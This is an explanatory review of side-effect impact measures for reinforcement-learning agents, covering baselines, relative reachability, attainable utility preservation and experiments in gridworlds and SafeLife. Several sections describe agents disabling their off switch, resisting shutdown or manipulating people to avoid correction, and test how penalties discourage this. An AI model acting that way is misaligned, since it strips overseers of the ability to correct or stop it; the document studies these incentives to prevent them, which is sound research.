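The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues ends with a problem with stepwise inaction that rollouts do not reduce. Suppose an agent is driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would send the car off the road. The baseline is then always a crash, so the measure does not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, it also penalises the agent for staying on the road.

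Lindner and colleagues note that a baseline of inaction since the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They add that no-op rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing after an action, also misjudge actions that need a follow-up. For example, an agent that jumps cannot prepare for its landing in the rollout. They suggest letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy instead.

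The underlying disagreement is about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not penalised for events it did not cause. The car example shows a problem with the second view, because the default can be so bad that comparing the agent with it hides real damage. The first view requires someone to define safe driving, which is the kind of work impact measures were supposed to spare designers. Krakovna and colleagues accept that following the road would be a better default, but find it hard to define such a policy without reference to the task.

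In the discussion below Vika's post, one reader proposed comparing each outcome with the current state. Turner replied that a running agent would then count its own shutdown as a huge change and try to avoid it. He suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for the no-op. If the baseline were a simple driver that stays in its lane, spilled coffee would count as an impact again, but the designers would first have to train that driver safely.

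Recent work in medicine uses a reference action chosen for each problem instead of the no-op. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise a treatment in proportion to the share of patients who do worse under it than they would have under the reference. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and leaves a patient worse off a quarter of the time.

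No patient receives both treatments at once, so Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two outcomes are correlated, and they recommend trying a range of values. Their penalty covers only harm to an outcome the designers already measure, so it could make a treatment policy more careful with patients but would not protect a vase that nobody had thought to include.

A human can also supply the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that may hand over control at any step. It compares the agent's performance with that expected from an agent that always hands over. On the winding road, the reference is then a human driver instead of a crash. Because Kosoy's reference is a level of performance, using it in an impact penalty would also require a model that predicts how the human would affect the rest of the world.

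## Measuring which states the agent can still reach

An impact penalty depends on how far the agent's current state is from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) measure this distance by which states the agent can still reach. Under this measure, breaking a vase adds to the penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

### Reachability and unreachability

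The reachability of state y from state x measures how quickly and reliably an agent in x could get to y if that were its only aim:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. A state has a reachability of 1 from itself. If γ_r is 0.9, a state four steps away has a reachability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, distance does not matter, and R is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent ever reaches y. This is called undiscounted reachability.

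Discounting matters for damage the agent could repair. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked about a broken vase that the agent could mend. Krakovna replied that the states with an intact vase are still reachable, but further away than if the agent had walked round the vase.

The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) is the reachability of the baseline state b from the current state s. Without discounting, it penalises only irreversible changes, but discounting makes it also penalise reversible ones, more heavily the longer they take to undo.

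Unreachability fails because a single irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can break 99 more without increasing the penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a "what the hell effect". The same flaw lets the omelette cook set the kitchen on fire at no extra penalty.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues replace the single question of whether the agent can return to the baseline with a question about every state. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

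d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ over y in S of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a world has ten states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If it pushes a box into a corner, it can reach only six, because it can't pull the box out again. Without discounting, the reachability of four states falls from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 4/10 = 0.4. If it pushes the box aside instead, it can still reach all ten, so the penalty is 0. If pushing the box aside made only the baseline unreachable, the penalty would be 0.1, whereas the unreachability measure would give 1 for either push.

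An appendix to the 2018 paper contains an example with two vases. The world has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it then breaks the second vase, it can reach only one of the four states, and the penalty relative to the start rises to 0.75.

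Breaking the second vase therefore adds less to the penalty than breaking the first. Each breakage halves the number of combinations the agent can still reach, so breaking k vases has a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The tenth adds only about 0.001. In a room with a hundred vases, an agent that has broken ten has almost as little reason to spare the rest as it would under unreachability.

One remedy is to count goals instead of exact states, where each goal is a set of states. If the measure averaged over a hundred goals, one for keeping each vase intact, every breakage would add 0.01. Krakovna mentioned the extension to sets of states on AXRP.

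### The box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. The agent can also take a slightly longer route by pushing the box to the right, and can still move it afterwards.

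Even the better route is irreversible, because the agent can push the box back to where it was but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that this is partly an artefact of a toy world, but argued that the example illustrates a real difference in degree. A box against a wall can still move in some directions, while a box in a corner can't move at all.

The score is 1 for the safe route and 0 for the unsafe one. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did agents using the unreachability penalty with any baseline. Agents using relative reachability scored close to 1 with every baseline, as did those using attainable utility, which extends the idea from states to reward functions. Nothing in this environment moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and inaction since the start are the same baseline, and the experiment compares only two distinct baselines.

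Increasing the penalty weight would not fix the unreachability measure. Both pushes raise the penalty to its maximum, so the agent still prefers the route with fewer moves.

### Penalising losses or all change

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both examples of what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

d(s; b) = Σ over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of it the agent can obtain from a given state, wₓ is its weight, and f turns the difference in Vₓ into a penalty. In relative reachability, each x is a state, Vₓ is its reachability, and every weight is 1/|S|. Designers could give some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

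The function f determines whether the measure penalises gains as well as losses. Relative reachability uses max(difference, 0), which penalises only losses. Attainable utility uses the absolute value of the difference, which penalises both. Either measure can use either function.

Penalising an agent for gaining options as well as losing them increases the penalty for disabling its off switch. Suppose there are nine states in which the agent is on and one in which it is off, and people will switch it off unless it intervenes. In the baseline, it can then reach only the "off" state. If it disables the switch, it can reach the nine "on" states but can no longer reach the "off" state. The penalty is 1/10 if only losses count and 10/10 if all changes count.

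Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. They argue that people must remain able to correct the agent's goal, and the agent must remain able to pursue the corrected one. Krakovna and colleagues found the predicted difference between the two kinds of penalty in a world where an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal. When the baseline was inaction since the start, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalised for all change did not. When the baseline was the starting state, no agent disabled the switch, probably because doing so is irreversible.

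*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* points out that penalising gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want. In the vase-rescue experiment, taking the vase off the belt lets the agent reach more states, so a measure that counts gains penalises the rescue.

### Future tasks

In 2018, relative reachability was a formula that matched its inventors' intuitions. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives almost the same measure from the idea that the agent will face a second, unknown task in the same room. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do possible later tasks. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. In a world without chance, the reward in state s is

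r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · (average of γⁿ over all tasks)

where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from s, and β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, this would simply be a reward for reversibility.

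In this form, the reward gives the agent an incentive to take the sushi from the hungry human, since some future task might need it. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy, usually doing nothing, from the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real one is rewarded only when both have finished. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. Because the reference agent let the human eat the sushi, it can never complete a task that needs sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by taking it.

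This reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability in a world without chance. If the agent needs five steps to reach a task's goal state, the reference agent needs three, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and the relative reachability penalty is 0.9³ − 0.9⁵ = 0.139. The two add up to 0.9³, which depends only on the reference agent, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the penalty.

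Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in such a world, an agent with no task reward cannot do better than by following the baseline policy. This is because the larger of n and n′ is never less than n′, so no policy can earn more from any future task than the baseline policy does. The proof does not cover worlds with chance events.

The team tested the method in the sushi and box worlds, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which the agent collects coins with boxes in the way. Coins disappear when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible, and the quickest routes leave boxes stuck against walls. The exact version computes the values directly, using a sample of ten future tasks. A cheaper version uses a small neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any state. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode after training:

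| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
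| Future tasks, network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the exact version with a baseline avoids every unwanted event in the worlds it can handle, but it runs out of memory with just three boxes. The network can handle three boxes, and it prevents about two-thirds of the side effects there. The network was held to a lower standard on the main task, because the team set β as high as possible while the agent still earned 90 per cent of the task reward, whereas the exact version had to earn all of it.

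### Why empowerment misses some damage

Empowerment is an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's actions could carry about its later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a world without chance, this equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight such states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.

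Researchers have considered both penalising and rewarding empowerment to limit side effects. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising it, reasoning that an agent with more control can do more damage. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions. Rewarding empowerment would discourage the agent from destroying its own options, but would also give it a reason to take the sushi.

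Penalising only a fall in empowerment relative to the baseline would remove the agent's reason to take the sushi, but Krakovna and colleagues show that it would miss some damage, because empowerment depends on how many states are reachable and not on which ones. Suppose an agent destroys a vase by putting it on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi. It can no longer reach states with an intact vase, but it can now reach states with uneaten sushi. If it gains as many states as it loses, its empowerment is unchanged and it receives no penalty for destroying the vase. Relative reachability compares the states one by one, so gaining one state can't cancel the loss of another.

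Another problem is that empowerment counts options nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can either let a person play with a board of seven useless switches or help them achieve any of four goals. At each step on the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none, so three steps allow 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Helping with the goals allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment offers the switches.

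Relative reachability with equal weights has the same weakness. Suppose an agent can set seven switches and bring about any one of four goals. The 128 switch patterns and five possible outcomes, counting "no goal achieved", make 640 states. Jamming the switches leaves five states within reach, for a penalty of 0.99. Blocking all four goals leaves 128, for a penalty of only 0.8.

### The cost of comparing every pair of states

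*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the work of estimating reachability grows with the square of the number of states, since the agent needs a value for each pair of states. A room with 20 objects, each either whole or broken, has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Each additional object quadruples the number of pairs. Krakovna adds that an agent doesn't know all the states when it begins training.

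She and her colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, and the sampled tasks and neural network in the 2020 paper are steps toward this. For large worlds, the 2018 paper also offers a version that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Without an allowance like this, returning a room to its earlier state would mean putting every air molecule back where it was.

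Someone then has to decide which states count as similar. Krakovna said on AXRP that the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. If people prefer green vases to red ones, for example, the description must include colour, but it can leave out the positions of molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features by itself, but she had not tested this.

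## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a small set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent is penalised whenever an action changes how much reward it could collect from them. Krakovna and colleagues derive relative reachability as a special case of AUP, apart from the treatment of gains, by giving every state its own auxiliary reward function, which gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise.

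Turner proposed the method in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a blog post from 2018. He began with the everyday idea that something has a bad impact on people if it makes them less able to achieve their goals. He then dropped "bad" and defined impact as any change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact by this definition because the agent can still do almost anything else with its remaining energy, which it couldn't do after turning the planet into paperclips.

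But the formula measures the agent's own ability, not that of the people around it. Filan questioned this in a 2021 AXRP interview with Turner, saying that a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner replied that a person's possible actions are very hard to specify. He argued that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they want, there is a limit to how much they can lose. He conceded that the agent's abilities don't always match people's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

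The 2018 post also contains a theorem called "no free attainable utility". If an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. A penalty that covers every possible goal therefore applies to any such action. The post used the set of all computable utility functions, which no real agent could evaluate. The 2019 version uses a small finite set, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because the other affected goal may not be in the set.

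### The penalty formula

For each auxiliary reward function Rᵢ, the agent has a Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward it could expect for that goal after taking action a. Turner and colleagues add up the changes across the auxiliary set:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the no-op, so the comparison uses the stepwise inaction baseline. They divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after a no-op:

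SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent's reward is then the task reward R minus the weighted ratio:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, and only the second requires the vase in its path. Under the no-op the two values are 10 and 6, so SCALE is 16. With λ = 0.67, the robot pays the following:

| Action | Value for goal 1 | Value for goal 2 | PENALTY | Amount subtracted from reward |
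|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Walk round it | 9.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

The robot also incurs a penalty for walking round the vase, because it ends up slightly further from places that matter for its other goals, but this penalty is much smaller than the one for breaking the vase. Suppose the penalty is 0.25 for breaking the vase and 0.008 for every other step on either route. In the room described at the start, the Q-value of the direct route then falls from 0.729 to about 0.46, and that of the detour from 0.590 to about 0.55, so the robot takes the detour.

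Dividing by SCALE is necessary because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If designers double every auxiliary reward, PENALTY and SCALE both double and the agent behaves as before. Adding a constant to every auxiliary reward does change its behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.996, one extra point of reward at every step raises each Q-value by 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. PENALTY stays the same, but SCALE rises from 16 to 516, so the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls from 0.25 to 0.008. Turner and colleagues prove that neither change affects the agent's behaviour if SCALE is instead the PENALTY of a mild reference action. The 2018 post suggested making a single paperclip.

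The formula also depends on having a suitable no-op. Filan asked why the agent should compare its actions with doing nothing rather than, say, moving left. Turner answered that doing nothing usually leaves the agent able to do the right thing later, and that if it doesn't, the agent isn't at fault. Some worlds have no such action. For example, an agent that must always move forward along a branching path gives up some options at every step.

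### Learning the auxiliary values

The agent can learn all these Q-values together. After it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it performs the same two calculations for each auxiliary goal in turn, and then for R_AUP:

target = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · (largest Qᵢ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

new Qᵢ(s, a) = old Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (target − old Qᵢ(s, a))

The target is a new estimate of the action's value for goal i. It is the reward the agent just earned under that goal plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target, where α is the learning rate.

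For example, suppose the old estimate for the vase goal is 6, the step earns 0.4 under that goal, the best value in the new state is 5.5 and γ is 0.9. The target is 0.4 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.35, and with α = 0.5 the new estimate is 5.675. The agent doesn't have to pursue the vase goal to learn this, because each step provides information about every goal. When it updates the values for R_AUP, it computes the reward from its current auxiliary estimates, so the penalty is unreliable early in training.

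Turner and colleagues prove that the learned Q-values for R_AUP converge with probability 1. The theorem assumes finite sets of states, actions and auxiliary goals, a discount factor below 1, and a SCALE that stays positive and converges. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while its policy gradually becomes greedy. The learning rates must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

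The proof starts from the known result that Q-learning converges when rewards are fixed, as they are for each auxiliary goal. PENALTY is a finite sum of differences between the learned Q-values, so it converges too, and so does its ratio to SCALE. Once R_AUP has almost stopped changing, Q-learning for R_AUP also converges.

The theorem does not prove that the agent behaves safely. It holds even if λ is 0 and the agent ignores side effects, or if the auxiliary goals are unrelated to anything the agent might damage. The agent converges on the best policy for R_AUP, which spares the vase only if the auxiliary goals and λ make that worthwhile. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists three limitations of AUP: it has no formal guarantee on how often violations occur, the agent needs Q-functions for the auxiliary goals, and designers have no principled way to choose λ to meet a safety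 target.

### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is off can't collect any reward, so if doing nothing leads to shutdown, both auxiliary values in the vase example are 0 in the baseline. Disabling the switch brings them back to 10 and 6.

A penalty on losses alone is then max(0 − 10, 0) + max(0 − 6, 0) = 0, so the agent can escape correction without penalty. A penalty on all change is 10 + 6 = 16. The agent also receives a penalty of 16 if it shuts itself down when people would have left it on, because the values then fall from 10 and 6 to 0. It therefore has a reason to accept shutdown but not to cause it. According to the 2018 post, the agent stops resisting shutdown once the penalty for resisting exceeds the extra utility it could gain by staying on.

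This depends on what shutdown does in the agent's world. In the off-switch experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, shutdown ended the episode. They note that the difference between the two kinds of penalty does not appear in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. This may be because a stuck agent still collects auxiliary reward for the state it is in, so its auxiliary values don't fall to zero.

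An agent could also leave its off-switch intact and persuade people not to use it. Turner said on AXRP that AUP does little to prevent such manipulation, except where the agent would manipulate people to gain power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible (open to correction by people).

### Looking more than one step ahead

The one-step formula fails if the agent has a second chance to disable the switch. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch immediately, this goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

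The Q-value of a no-op assumes that the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, which means disabling the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues put the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, so the PENALTY for disabling the switch now is 250 − 249 = 1. If the agent kept doing nothing, it would shut down and the goal would be worth 0, making PENALTY 250. Once PENALTY is divided by a SCALE of 249 and multiplied by 0.67, the agent loses only 0.003 in reward instead of 0.67.

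The inaction rollouts described earlier correct this. By the end of the simulations, the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did not, so the comparison includes nearly the full difference of 250. But the agent needs a model of the world to run the simulations, and ordinary Q-learning does not require one.

### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

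| World | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Options | The agent pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently |
| Damage | The agent bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | The agent disables its off switch |
| Offset | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back |
| Interference | The agent blocks a pallet that is on its way to a person |

An episode lasts at most 20 steps. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. It earns 1 for reaching a goal square or, in Offset, for rescuing the vase. The side effect subtracts 2 from a performance score hidden from the agent. In Correction, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

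Each auxiliary reward function gives every state a random number between 0 and 1, so it contains no information about crates, people or vases. The default settings were 30 of these functions, λ = 0.67, γ = 0.996 and a learning rate of 1. The agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes to learn the auxiliary values, then mostly chose the action with the highest learned value for R_AUP for another 2,000 episodes. Turner and colleagues averaged the learning agent's performance over 50 trials.

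The experiments compared seven agents. The standard agent is a Q-learner with no penalty, and model-free AUP is a Q-learner with the one-step penalty. The other five plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They are AUP itself, three versions of AUP with one change each, and relative reachability. The three changes are using the starting state as the baseline, using inaction since the start as the baseline, and penalising only decreases. Relative reachability uses inaction since the start as its baseline, penalises only decreases and has a λ of 0.2.

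| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
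| Decrease-only AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The standard agent passes Offset and Interference because these worlds test for bad incentives that a penalty can create, and it has no penalty. The agent with a starting-state baseline fails Interference, and the one with an inaction baseline fails Offset, because of the incentives described earlier.

Correction is the hardest of the five worlds, and four of the six agents with a penalty fail it. Model-free AUP disables the off-switch because it looks only one step ahead. Starting-state AUP compares its options with those it had at the start, when it could still disable the switch, so disabling it changes little. Decrease-only AUP and relative reachability also fail because they don't penalise the agent for gaining options by staying on.

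If the penalty weight λ exceeds 1, the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't collect reward for any auxiliary goal. All the auxiliary values fall to 0, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This reward is 0.33 when λ = 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1.

Model-free and starting-state AUP leave the off switch alone only when λ is above 1, because the goal is then not worth reaching. Full AUP probably passes at λ = 0.67 because the penalties for disabling the switch and ending the episode are roughly 0.67 each, which together exceed the reward of 1.

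The discount factor γ also has a useful range. If γ is low, the auxiliary values depend mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent is penalised heavily even for ordinary movement. In Options, model-free AUP did best with γ at about 0.996. Performance fell at values closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

Each planning variant of AUP changes only one design choice, so these results are good evidence about those choices. They are weaker evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability, because the relative reachability agent also differed from AUP in its baseline and its treatment of gains. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised all change.

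Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, omits relative reachability from the table and states more firmly that it would pass. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues partly support this. Relative reachability avoided offsetting when they used the stepwise baseline, and it left the off switch alone when it penalised all change, but they did not test both choices together in the off-switch world.

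If the two measures would do equally well here, the main advantage of AUP is that it needs less computation, because the agent learns one Q-function for each auxiliary goal and doesn't have to compare every pair of states.

### Why random goals can protect the right one

The most surprising result is that random auxiliary goals discourage side effects. Turner and colleagues varied the number of goals and found that five were enough. If the values of different goals were unrelated, designers would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage the side effect. Turner and colleagues conclude that the values are correlated, so an action that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others, including the correct one.

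This fits with everyday experience. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though the two goals are unrelated. But the correlation is an empirical finding from very small worlds, and the 2019 paper doesn't prove it. Turner said on AXRP that he had no formal explanation at the time, only intuitive ones, such as that an agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals, while an agent that becomes faster can achieve most of them more easily. His search for a formal answer led to his later work on why agents with many different goals would seek power.

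A rough calculation shows why a few goals can be enough to detect a large loss of options. Suppose a world has 40 states and pushing a crate into a corner puts half of them out of reach. A random goal has a 50 per cent chance of losing its best state, so the chance that none of five goals loses its best state is 1 in 32. Smaller losses are easier to miss. If an action puts 1 per cent of the states in a larger world out of reach, the chance that no goal loses its best state is 95 per cent with five random goals and 74 per cent with 30.

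The penalty must also be large enough to affect the agent's choice. The highest of 40 random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.976 on average, and the highest of 20 is 0.952. If we ignore the time it takes to reach each state, the push lowers the auxiliary values by about 2.4 per cent, which gives a penalty of about 0.016. A detour of two extra steps lowers the agent's discounted reward by less than 0.01 at γ = 0.996, so the agent still has a reason to take it.

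With 4,000 states, losing half of them would add only about 0.0002 to the penalty, because some state with a reward close to 1 would almost always remain reachable. Designers could not make up for this by raising λ, since the agent stops finishing its task once λ exceeds 1. Random rewards of this kind therefore suit small worlds better than large ones.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a theoretical reason to preserve the ability to pursue many goals. In their model, a person knows the true reward function but the assistant does not. The person reveals it at a random time, with probability p at each step. Until then, the assistant does best by maximising the following reward with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ:

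R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(s∅) − V_R(s)]

R̄ is the average of all the reward functions the person might reveal. V_R(s) is the most reward the assistant could earn from state s if R were the true reward function. The state s∅ is the one the assistant would have reached by following a fixed policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. E is the average over the possible reward functions and over chance events in the baseline.

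This looks much like AUP, with R̄ as the task reward and p/(1 − p) as the penalty weight. For example, if the person has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the reward at each step (p = 0.1), the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. If the assistant could earn 8 on average in the baseline state but only 5 after breaking some equipment, it loses 0.11 × 3 = 0.33 at every step while that gap remains. If the person is more likely to correct the assistant soon, keeping its options open matters more relative to the current reward.

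The model doesn't justify every part of AUP. It assumes that the person will reveal the true reward whatever the assistant does, so its formula has no absolute value and the assistant earns more by increasing its abilities. In practice, as Turner and colleagues point out, an agent with more power might prevent people from correcting it, which is why AUP penalises gains in ability. The model also averages over the reward functions the person might reveal, so it doesn't show that five random ones can replace them.

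Designers can choose auxiliary goals instead of generating them at random. In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. The Q-functions from this training would serve as the auxiliary set when the agent was given a more ambitious task. The agent would then lose reward for breaking vases, making messes or damaging the machines that make widgets, without a separate penalty for each kind of accident. Turner and colleagues expected a few relevant goals like these to be enough even when the agent can see only part of its surroundings, but had not tested this.

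## From small gridworlds to language-model agents

The gridworlds of 2019 had a few dozen states each, so the agent could store a random reward and a set of Q-values for each one. This stops working when there are too many states to list. The agent then almost never sees the same state twice, so it has to estimate its auxiliary values with a neural network that generalises from visited states to similar ones. But if every state has its own random reward, nearly identical states have unrelated rewards, and the network has no pattern to learn.

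Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced the table of random numbers with a reward that a network derives from pictures of the world. They tested this version of AUP in SafeLife, the 2019 set of test worlds, which has billions of states. The networks were tiny by current standards, and no run needed more than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory.

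### The SafeLife world

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that each come to life, die or stay the same at every step, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. Cells in the eight squares around the agent don't appear or die on their own, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

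In some tasks the agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas, and in others for removing red cells. Green cells, like the vase, are fragile and ignored by the task reward. At the end of each episode, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells with the arrangement that would have existed if the agent had never acted. The side-effect score, which the agent never observes, is a distance between the two arrangements. It is 0 if the agent leaves the green cells alone and rises by about 4 for each pattern it disturbs.

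### One learned number as the auxiliary reward

AUP training had three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and collects pictures of the grid. An autoencoder then trains on them. This is a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each picture and a decoder tries to rebuild it. Here the encoder may keep only a single number, and that number becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, the agent learns Q-values for this auxiliary reward.
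3. For the last 3.9 million steps, those Q-values stay fixed. A new agent learns the task with the usual AUP penalty, the change in auxiliary value compared with a no-op. The weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

Raising λ gradually matters because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task may avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The encoder gets no information about which cells are valuable. The number it outputs has no particular meaning, but it depends on the scene in a regular way, so a network can learn to predict it.

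Turner and colleagues also prove that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. Suppose auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can travel between two states with certainty in at most k steps in either direction. The most reward it can obtain from the two states then differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, as in SafeLife, and k = 5, this limit is 4.7, while the largest possible difference is 33.3. The result does not show that irreversible actions receive a large penalty, because that depends on whether the auxiliary reward involves what the agent destroyed.

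### Scores and failures in SafeLife

The main comparison was with an agent trained on the task reward alone using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm. The AUP agent used the same algorithm with the penalty added.

| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
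| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

AUP did worst on the second and fourth tasks. Among the additional green cells, it earned less reward than PPO, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. When removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects.

Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. In the three tasks without random yellow cells, this agent earned less task reward than AUP but caused fewer side effects when removing red cells and when building among the additional green cells. The starting-state baseline suits a static world, and once yellow cells began to appear at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. A version of AUP that replaced the encoder with a random formula applied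 to a shrunken picture gave little benefit in most tasks, although it roughly halved side effects in the task with yellow cells.

The small gridworlds needed about five auxiliary rewards for good performance, but in SafeLife a single one worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that one is enough because goals are correlated, as the earlier experiments had suggested, but they could not explain why adding more made performance worse. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

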